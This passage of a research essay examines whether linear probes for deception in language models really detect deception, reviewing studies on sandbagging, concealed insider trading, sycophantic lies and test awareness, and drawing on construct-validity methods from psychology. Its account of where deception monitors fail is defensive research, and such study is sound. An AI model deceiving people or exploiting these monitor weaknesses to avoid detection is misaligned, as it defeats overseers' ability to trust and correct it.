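*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) uses this case to show that *lie* and *deceptive statement* do not apply to exactly the same statements. Berger trained probes for three small models on true and false statements, then tested them on answers to 97 questions. The probes flagged 79% to 84% of lies, 47% to 57% of misleading truths and 18% to 28% of honest answers.

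When the training statements appeared as answers to questions, the probes flagged more of the misleading truths (64% to 82%) and fewer of the honest answers (5% to 19%). Berger suggests that these probes may detect something about deceptiveness. They may also detect the concept *irrelevant answer*. For example, one misleading reply to a question about what hippos eat was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras.

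### Defining deception by a pair of prompts

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research tried instead to detect the intention to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method.

1. Take a simple factual statement and present it as the model's reply, once after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a dishonest one.
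2. Record the activations for the reply, leaving out the last five tokens (words or pieces of words). The probe might see only "The blue whale is the", before the word that makes the statement true or false.
3. Train a probe to tell which prompt came first.

The labels in these examples record which character the model was told to play. Since no model lied in the examples, *playing a dishonest character* is a more accurate description than *deceptive*. The evidence that the probes detect a broader concept comes from testing them elsewhere. On Llama-3.3-70B, they separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, including responses in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test (*sandbagging*). The model wrote these responses itself, in situations quite unlike the training examples. However, the probes also flagged some harmless replies.

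Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out what their performance depends on. The pair of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts explained 71.0%. The researchers infer that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than the content of statements.

This result is unsurprising because the prompts are the only systematic difference between the positive and the comparison examples. It fits the concepts *intends to deceive* and *instructed to deceive* equally well.

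The researchers then wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

| Prompt pair | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| a general honest/deceptive pair | 0.689 |
| the single pair that did best on a small validation sample | 0.721 |
| the best pair for each dataset, chosen after the fact | 0.797 |

The last figure is probably too optimistic as a forecast, because picking the best of many probes after seeing the results would raise the average even if the probes differed only by chance. But chance does not explain the whole increase. When the researchers picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. On artificial datasets made for each type of deception, the matching probe was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with three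 expected by chance, and it beat the general probe in 12 of the 16.

Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the general probe may classify truthful answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. In one case, a prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and the model answered truthfully. The general probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies did not.

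### True, or as instructed

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that separates whether a statement is true from whether it follows instructions. They put true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user who gives this prompt expects false statements, so the researchers counted the true ones as lies.

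A probe that detected only falsehood would rank every one of these "lies" below the other statements, for an AUROC of 0. A probe that detected only departures from the instruction would score 1. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55, so neither description fits them. In the other direction, a probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which is a partly reversed ranking. (It stretches the word to call a true statement a lie because the user asked for a false one. The test is therefore better at separating truth from compliance than honesty from dishonesty.)

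When trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logic, and events in fiction, the same probes worked on the other four. But they failed again, with an AUROC close to chance, on *sycophantic* lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.

### Transfer from one dataset to another

In August 2026 a researcher tested probes on five smaller models, of 1 to 9 billion parameters, using Apollo's datasets for role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. Each probe was trained on one dataset. On new examples from that dataset, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91. On the other two datasets, the mean over 30 tests was 0.468. In all five models, probes trained on role-play usually ranked deceptive examples below honest ones when tested on sandbagging, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

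These results provide little evidence about the original probes. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses, so the smaller models were processing lies they had not generated. The datasets also differ in format, since the role-play data are conversations and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. Even the smallest model's probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99 when trained and tested on the sandbagging data, which suggests that something in the format reveals the label.

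Other studies have found the same problem. Nathalie Kirch and colleagues tested probes for eight kinds of model behaviour, and the deception probe's performance fell the most when the data came from a different domain. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) cite the same work for the finding that probes do worse when trained on text that the model did not write. They also measured transfer across six datasets on Llama-3.3-70B itself. Probes averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the others, and 6 of the 30 transfers were below chance. Probes did better on this model than on the smaller ones, though the datasets and methods also differed.

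### Surface features

Probes may transfer poorly because they learned superficial features of their examples. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports evidence for this in the Gemma 3 models. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but failed when the style of the text changed. After training on text in varied styles, they averaged about 0.98 on styles that were not in the training data.

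Al Zami and colleagues identified one such feature, denial of knowledge, in a dataset where a model that has been shown to know the answer to a hazardous question may claim not to know it. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial as a lie, without using any activations, has an AUROC of 0.916.

The researchers had the model play characters who falsely deny knowing something and characters who are candid, then took the difference between the mean activations for the two groups. Used as a lie detector, the resulting direction flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials of knowledge. It flagged none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge, so it apparently detected the model saying "I don't know" rather than lying.

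They then kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The three main directions built from role-play scored between 0.71 and 0.72, which is better than guessing but below the best random direction, at 0.733. A direction built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial, scored 0.793. This direction may reflect what the model knows, but the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so it could also have detected a difference in the questions. The results also varied between models. On Mistral, one of the role-play directions beat the random ones.

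Surface features also explain reversed rankings well. A probe that scores 0.157 must be responding to something that accompanies deception in one dataset and honesty in the other. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports a related pattern. The directions a probe weights heavily seem to encode surface features of its training data, while the directions that transfer seem to encode the same contrast more abstractly.

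### Several concepts under one name

Another explanation is that "deception" covers several concepts, so we shouldn't expect a probe for one to detect the others. The word does cover different things, as Bronston's answer shows. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained separate probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and found that the type of lie in the training data substantially changes what the probes can detect.

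A word can cover many kinds of thing and still stand for one concept, as "mammal" does. The relevant test is whether the model treats kinds of deception differently, and it seems to distinguish fewer of them than people do. Natarajan and colleagues compared the scores of their 16 probes, each for one type of deception, and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 among those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies. The 16 types formed four groups, one of which contained only *counterfeit* (made-up sources).

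Sycophantic lies support this explanation better. Ying and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 before that training and 0.62 after it. Both tests used the same kind of data, so the training must have changed how the model represents such lies.

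### No single representation

The model may also have nothing that corresponds to deception in general. Kumar rejects the single-direction hypothesis because one direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes using five or more dimensions recovered the signal.

However, Ying and colleagues trained one linear probe on all their datasets together, and it did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. They conclude that general directions exist alongside specific ones, and that training on a single dataset fails to find the general ones.

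Pooled training can succeed even if the model represents nothing in common, though. Suppose that it has k unrelated directions u₁, …, u_k, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. In dataset i, honest statements have activations u_i and lies have −u_i. The sum w = u₁ + … + u_k then gives

w·u_i = 1 for honest statements, and w·(−u_i) = −1 for lies,

so a single probe is right about every dataset. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that their general direction may be a combination of this sort. When they shifted activations along it, a smaller model became slightly worse at preferring correct answers to incorrect ones, whereas most of the specific directions made it slightly better.

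A dataset left out of training is a better test, because w would score 0 on anything in a new, perpendicular direction. Al Zami and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on five datasets had a mean AUROC of 0.850 on the sixth, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one. Without the hazardous questions, the figure was 0.915. This is good evidence that different kinds of lie have something in common in that model. *Rift* (2026) likewise found that deception probes transferred between formats, languages and families of small models, although differences in the prompts may explain part of the result.

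A probe may still learn something the lies share other than deception. In four of the six datasets that Al Zami and colleagues used, the prompt instructs or encourages the model to lie, and all the lies in *Rift* were instructed. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 13 models that had learned to lie through training, after checking their written reasoning to confirm that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors that used activations or the probabilities of the model's words had worked on prompted lies, but were much less accurate on these models. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still performed well, partly because the check had favoured models whose beliefs were visible there. We would expect the other detectors' drop in accuracy if the probes had largely learned *instructed to lie*, but training a model to lie may also change its activations in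 other ways.

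## How to check which concept a probe has picked out

Psychologists faced this problem long before probes existed. They can score a person's anxiety with a questionnaire, but they can't check the score by observing anxiety directly. The *construct validity* of a score is the degree to which the evidence supports reading it as a measure of the intended property.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Someone who claims only that X predicts sweating needs no further evidence. But someone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety has to address the rival explanation that it measures ambition, since ambitious students might also sweat at such news. Suppose X also correlates with how tense other students think a person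 is (0.45) and with how much an electric shock impairs the person's thinking (0.55). These results fit anxiety better than ambition. If X hardly correlates with career aims, social class or values, it is fairly safe to reject ambition.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, sort such evidence into two kinds. *Convergent* evidence is agreement with other measures of the same property, preferably ones that work in very different ways. *Discriminant* evidence is a lack of agreement with measures of other properties. A test of "social intelligence" lacked discriminant evidence when R. L. Thorndike studied it in 1936. Its subtests on memory for faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, and at 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of mental alertness, so the scores were not evidence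 of a separate social intelligence.

Using different methods matters because measurements can agree just because they share a method. When schoolchildren rated their classmates, the ratings for courtesy correlated 0.74 with the ratings for honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children had probably rated their general impression of each classmate.

Two properties can also go together in the world. Restaurants with good food tend to have good service, so even a perfect measure of service would correlate with the quality of the food. But its score should not depend on the food when the service stays the same.

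### Two scores with the same accuracy

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows in a few lines why accuracy can't reveal whether a score meets this requirement. Let T be 1 if the target concept applies and 0 if it doesn't, and let N do the same for a nuisance attribute. The table compares the score T with two that also depend on N. (The last column is an addition to Klein's argument.)

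| Target T | Nuisance N | Score T | Score T + 0.5N | Score T + 1.5N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

T and T + 0.5N both rank every positive example above every negative one, so both have an AUROC of 1. But changing N while holding T fixed changes only the second score, by 0.5.

A score can depend even more on the nuisance with almost no loss of AUROC. T + 1.5N ranks a pair wrongly only when the positive example lacks the nuisance and the negative one has it. If T and N agree in 90% of the examples in each class, such pairs make up 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of all positive-negative pairs, and the AUROC is 0.99. Even N alone would have an AUROC of 0.90.

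Klein then measured how much real probes depend on a nuisance, using the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In each of four settings, T and N agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training texts, where 50% means they were unrelated. Klein trained 70 ordinary probes per setting, varying the layer and method, and fitted each to three samples of texts. Klein tested them on pairs of texts that differed only in the nuisance. For restaurant reviews, people had rewritten the opinion of the food and left the opinion of the service unchanged. For the other settings, a language model made the edits, for instance by swapping pronouns and first names in a biography or replacing "doesn't work" with "fails".

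The table shows results for Qwen at 90% agreement. It covers only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01. A shift of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target does.

| Target | Nuisance | Average shift when only the nuisance changes |
|---|---|---|
| good or bad service | opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 |
| surgeon or nurse | gender | 0.09–0.42 |
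| negative product review | writing in the first person | 0.11–0.22 |
| negative product review | words such as "not" and "never" | 0.03–0.12 |

So for some of the service probes, changing the opinion of the food moved the score most of the way from good service to bad. The corresponding range in Gemma was 0.25 to 0.63. More accurate probes did not reliably depend less on the nuisance. The rank correlation between accuracy and dependence ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across the settings. All the most accurate service probes responded strongly when the opinion of the *service* changed, whether or not they also responded to the opinion of the food, so convergent evidence did not distinguish between them either.

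The training examples caused most of this. In ordinary product reviews, displeased and pleased people write in the first person about equally often (66% and 68%), but probes trained on a sample where first-person writing and opinion were correlated came to depend on the first person. When T and N were unrelated in the training texts, the average shift nearly disappeared in three of the settings. In the restaurant reviews, it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28 for Qwen. Individual service scores still moved by about 0.25 of the gap when the food opinion changed, but some rose and others fell.

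These figures depend on the quality of the edits. Two language models screened every pair. On the restaurant reviews, which have human labels, 94% of the pairs they accepted were correct. The edits to negation were worse, and two other models flagged 12% to 22% of the accepted ones for changing the opinion or a fact, or for breaking the text.

### Checks and the rivals they exclude

Edited pairs are the most direct check, but they are often hard to make. The table applies this check and the others to a probe for *horse*.

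| Check | A rival it can exclude | A rival that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| random labels | a memorised list of the training pictures | *grass* |
| horses off grass, and grass without horses | *grass*, if it outweighs *horse* | *grazing animal* |
| equal shares of grass in both sets | *grass*, in most cases | *fence* |
| drawings instead of photographs | *blurred background* | *four-legged animal* |
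| removing the direction for grass | *grass*, in part | *saddle* |
| adding grass to a picture | *grass* | *saddle* |
| changing the network's activations | anything the network does not use | any rival that it does use |

### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether probes find information in a network or memorise their training labels. Their probes assigned each word in a sentence to one of 45 parts of speech. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

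A linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it was so good at memorising that its accuracy was weak evidence about the network.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses selectivity instead of raw accuracy to track when language models acquire 12 concepts during training. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task differs from the real one in more than its labels. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the ideal learner for the control task only memorises.

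The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in claiming that high selectivity indicates that the network genuinely encodes the target property. A service probe could have high selectivity and still have the wrong concept. If it relied on the opinion of the food, it would do badly on random labels, because random labels are unrelated to both food and service, and so its selectivity would be high.

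Researchers can design the random labels to rule out a particular rival concept. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state occurs. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. The real probes outperformed this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another, which a probe that detected only position could not do.

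Random labels can also show that 0.5 is the wrong baseline. Several groups have built probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and have reported the score from the best layer. Picking the best of many layers raises the score even if the direction means nothing. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, rebuilt one group's directions with the labels swapped at random within each pair of examples. For four models, the scores of these meaningless directions were 70% to 116% as far from 0.5 as the published scores.

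### Examples in which target and nuisance conflict

If horses usually stand on grass, a researcher can restrict the test to images of horses without grass and grass without horses. These conflict examples are the two middle rows in the table of scores. T + 1.5N scores grass without horses above horses without grass, so its AUROC drops from 0.99 to 0. But T + 0.5N still ranks them correctly, because it gives the target more weight than the nuisance. Conflict examples therefore reveal a strong dependence on the nuisance but can miss a weaker one.

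These examples can also make a bad score look good. Every positive lacks the nuisance and every negative has it, so the score −N, which depends only on the nuisance, ranks them perfectly. That score would fail on ordinary examples, so a probe has to pass both tests.

The check found a serious fault in a fifth setting, which Klein reports separately because most of its edits were unusable. The target was *toxic comment* and the nuisance was a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. At 90% agreement, all the most accurate probes had an AUROC below 0.5 on conflict examples. They tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither.

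Conflict examples are also useful for choosing among probes. When Klein picked the Qwen probe that did best on them, instead of the one with the highest AUROC on ordinary examples, the average shift fell from 0.69 to 0.54 for service and from 0.22 to 0.13 for occupation. Average AUROC fell by at most 0.012 in any of the four main settings. Choosing a probe this way requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts.

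### Balanced sets

It seems better to prevent the problem by putting the nuisance equally often in both example sets. Klein's results at 50% agreement suggest that this usually works. It can still fail because a maximum-margin classifier will use a nuisance that separates the examples nearest the boundary, even if the target's own features separate the classes perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*.

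Suppose that one unit in a layer responds to horses and another to grass.

| Picture | Horse unit | Grass unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| large horse on a beach | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| distant horse on grass | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| beach without a horse | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| grass without a horse | −3 | 1 | −2 |

Half the pictures in each set show grass, so the sets are balanced. The horse unit alone separates the sets with the nearest pictures at a distance of 1 from the boundary, but the sum of the horse and grass units separates them with every picture at 2/√2, or about 1.41. A classifier trained to maximize the margin will therefore give grass as much weight as horses. Adding grass to a beach picture raises the grass unit by 2, which moves the score by half the gap between the classes.

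This happens because the difficult picture with a horse shows grass and the difficult picture without a horse does not. The difference of means is (4, 0), which has no grass component. Someone who balances the sets should therefore check that the difficult examples are balanced too, or compare the classifier with the difference of means.

The properties in a set of examples may not need to be perfectly balanced. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They varied the correlation between two of these properties, for instance by pairing positive sentiment with science more or less often. Probes recovered the properties equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and worse beyond that. Klein's 90% agreement rate amounts to a correlation of 0.8, so the large shifts in that study are consistent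 with this threshold.

### New sources and new wording

Testing a probe on examples from another source can reveal a rival concept that nobody had thought of. If a horse probe works on photographs but fails on drawings, something about the photographs was helping it. The poor transfer of deception probes between datasets was a warning of this kind. Success rules out only the rivals that would give different answers from the target concept on the new examples. A probe that detects four legs, for example, could pass on both photographs and drawings, because horses have four legs in both.

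Noël found that changing the wording of the examples can matter more than adding examples. He wrote six ways to tell a model that it was being tested and six ways to suggest ordinary use, then paired them in all 36 combinations around identical tasks. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built from different wordings had a cosine of 0.37. Across four sizes of one model, awareness of being tested appeared to increase with size under some wordings and decrease under others.

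The new examples can also contain cues that reveal their labels. A classifier given only the words in each prompt, and none of the model's activations, separated the two classes in the usual test set for this concept with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" indicated a test, and words such as "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use. Even a perfect score on that set therefore can't rule out that the probe has picked out the concept *multiple-choice question* instead.

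### Removing a nuisance direction

If n is a vector of length 1 that stands for the nuisance, a researcher can subtract it from every activation list a before training the probe:

a′ = a − (a·n)n.

For each value of the target, Klein calculated the difference between mean activations with and without the nuisance, then removed these differences. For the probe that tells surgeons from nurses in Qwen, the average shift caused by changing the gender fell from 0.22 to 0.07, with almost no loss of accuracy. The method is harder to apply when the target and the nuisance have similar directions. In the restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, so removing one removes much of the other.

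If n comes from an ordinary classifier for the nuisance, it may contain some of the target, for the reason Kumar and colleagues proved. Suppose that one unit stands for profession and another for gender, and that a gender classifier has the direction (1, 1)/√2 because the two are correlated in the examples. Two people at (1, 3) and (1, −1) have the same profession. Removing the direction moves the first to (−1, 1) and leaves the second where it was. Their profession values now have opposite signs, so a profession classifier that had ignored gender would assign them different professions.

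Kumar and colleagues therefore also criticise *amnesic probing*, which removes a concept's direction from a network and treats any loss of performance as evidence that the network was using the concept. Performance may instead have dropped because the removal damaged something else.

### Intervening on the network

Even a probe for the right concept may rely on information that the network doesn't use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), using a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. They had instructed the model to judge statements incorrectly. To analyze its activations, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They ranked the features twice, by how closely each matched the probe's direction and by how strongly each affected the model's choice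 between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

Deleting features that were high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers. Deleting the same number of features that were high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. So the model uses part of what the probe reads, and much of the rest has little effect on its answers.

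A statistically significant probe score is not enough to show that a direction affects the behaviour being studied. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports tests that removed directions found by probes in three models. Removing the directions that scored 0.632 and 0.710 did not change the behaviour, although the first had clearly beaten a comparison with shuffled labels. Removing one that scored 0.778 reduced the behaviour by 4.8 percentage points.

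An intervention shows that the network uses something, but not what that thing stands for. In one test by Tiwari and colleagues, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, with no gain in accuracy. Features for *commonly believed* could have had the same effect. A probe can also be useful as a monitor without passing this check, just as a thermometer can show that a patient has a fever without measuring anything that causes it.

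Interventions can also reveal overlap that other measures miss. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, most sparse autoencoder features were associated with only one of the four properties, although each property was spread over about ten features. But when the researchers increased the feature that best matched a property, the other properties changed too. For every type of autoencoder they tested, the effect on the intended property was on average only 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined effect on the others. Ordinary probes recovered the properties better than the autoencoders did, except when two properties almost always occurred together.

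The side effects arose because each feature affected several properties by itself, but measurements of what it correlated with had not shown this. Changing two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features were not interfering with each other. The experiments used small models and artificial sentences, so the figures may not hold for larger systems.

### Which rivals need excluding

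Except for tests on new sources, each of these checks starts from a rival concept that someone has named, and passing it rules out only that rival. Klein's edits show how much a service score depends on the food, but not whether it also depends on the price of the meal or the length of the review. Klein therefore calls passing such tests necessary evidence of construct validity but not proof of it. Cronbach and Meehl said of psychological tests in general that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct.'"

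Sometimes the rival concept is easy to name. For example, a probe for a model's final answer, applied while the model is still reasoning, may detect only that the model is about to mention that answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) recommends that researchers also report how well the activations predict the next mention, and show that the signal for the final answer remains when the two are compared. It adds that a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is missing.

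One could reply that it isn't necessary to exclude every rival concept. Cronbach and Meehl describe an employer who gives job applicants a test with blocks. The employer doesn't care about blocks, or which ability the test measures, as long as the scores predict who will do the job well. Similarly, a restaurant chain that wants to know roughly how many of its reviews complain about service can use a probe that also responds to food, provided it has checked the totals and food and service keep varying together as before.

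I think this is right for a fixed task on a steady supply of similar cases. It also keeps the list of rivals manageable, because the use determines which ones matter. If the chain wants to reward its best waiters, the probe has to work on reviews that praise the waiter and complain about the soup, so the chain has to rule out food as a rival. It probably doesn't have to rule out use of the first person.

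The reply is weaker when the cases are new. Cronbach and Meehl also describe a counsellor who has to predict how someone will behave in situations where nobody has tried the test. The counsellor has to rely on the claim that the test measures anxiety, so it matters what else the test might measure. Someone who uses a probe to watch for deception is in the same position. The lies that matter most may be unlike any in the examples, and it is hard to say in advance which rival concepts will not fit those lies.
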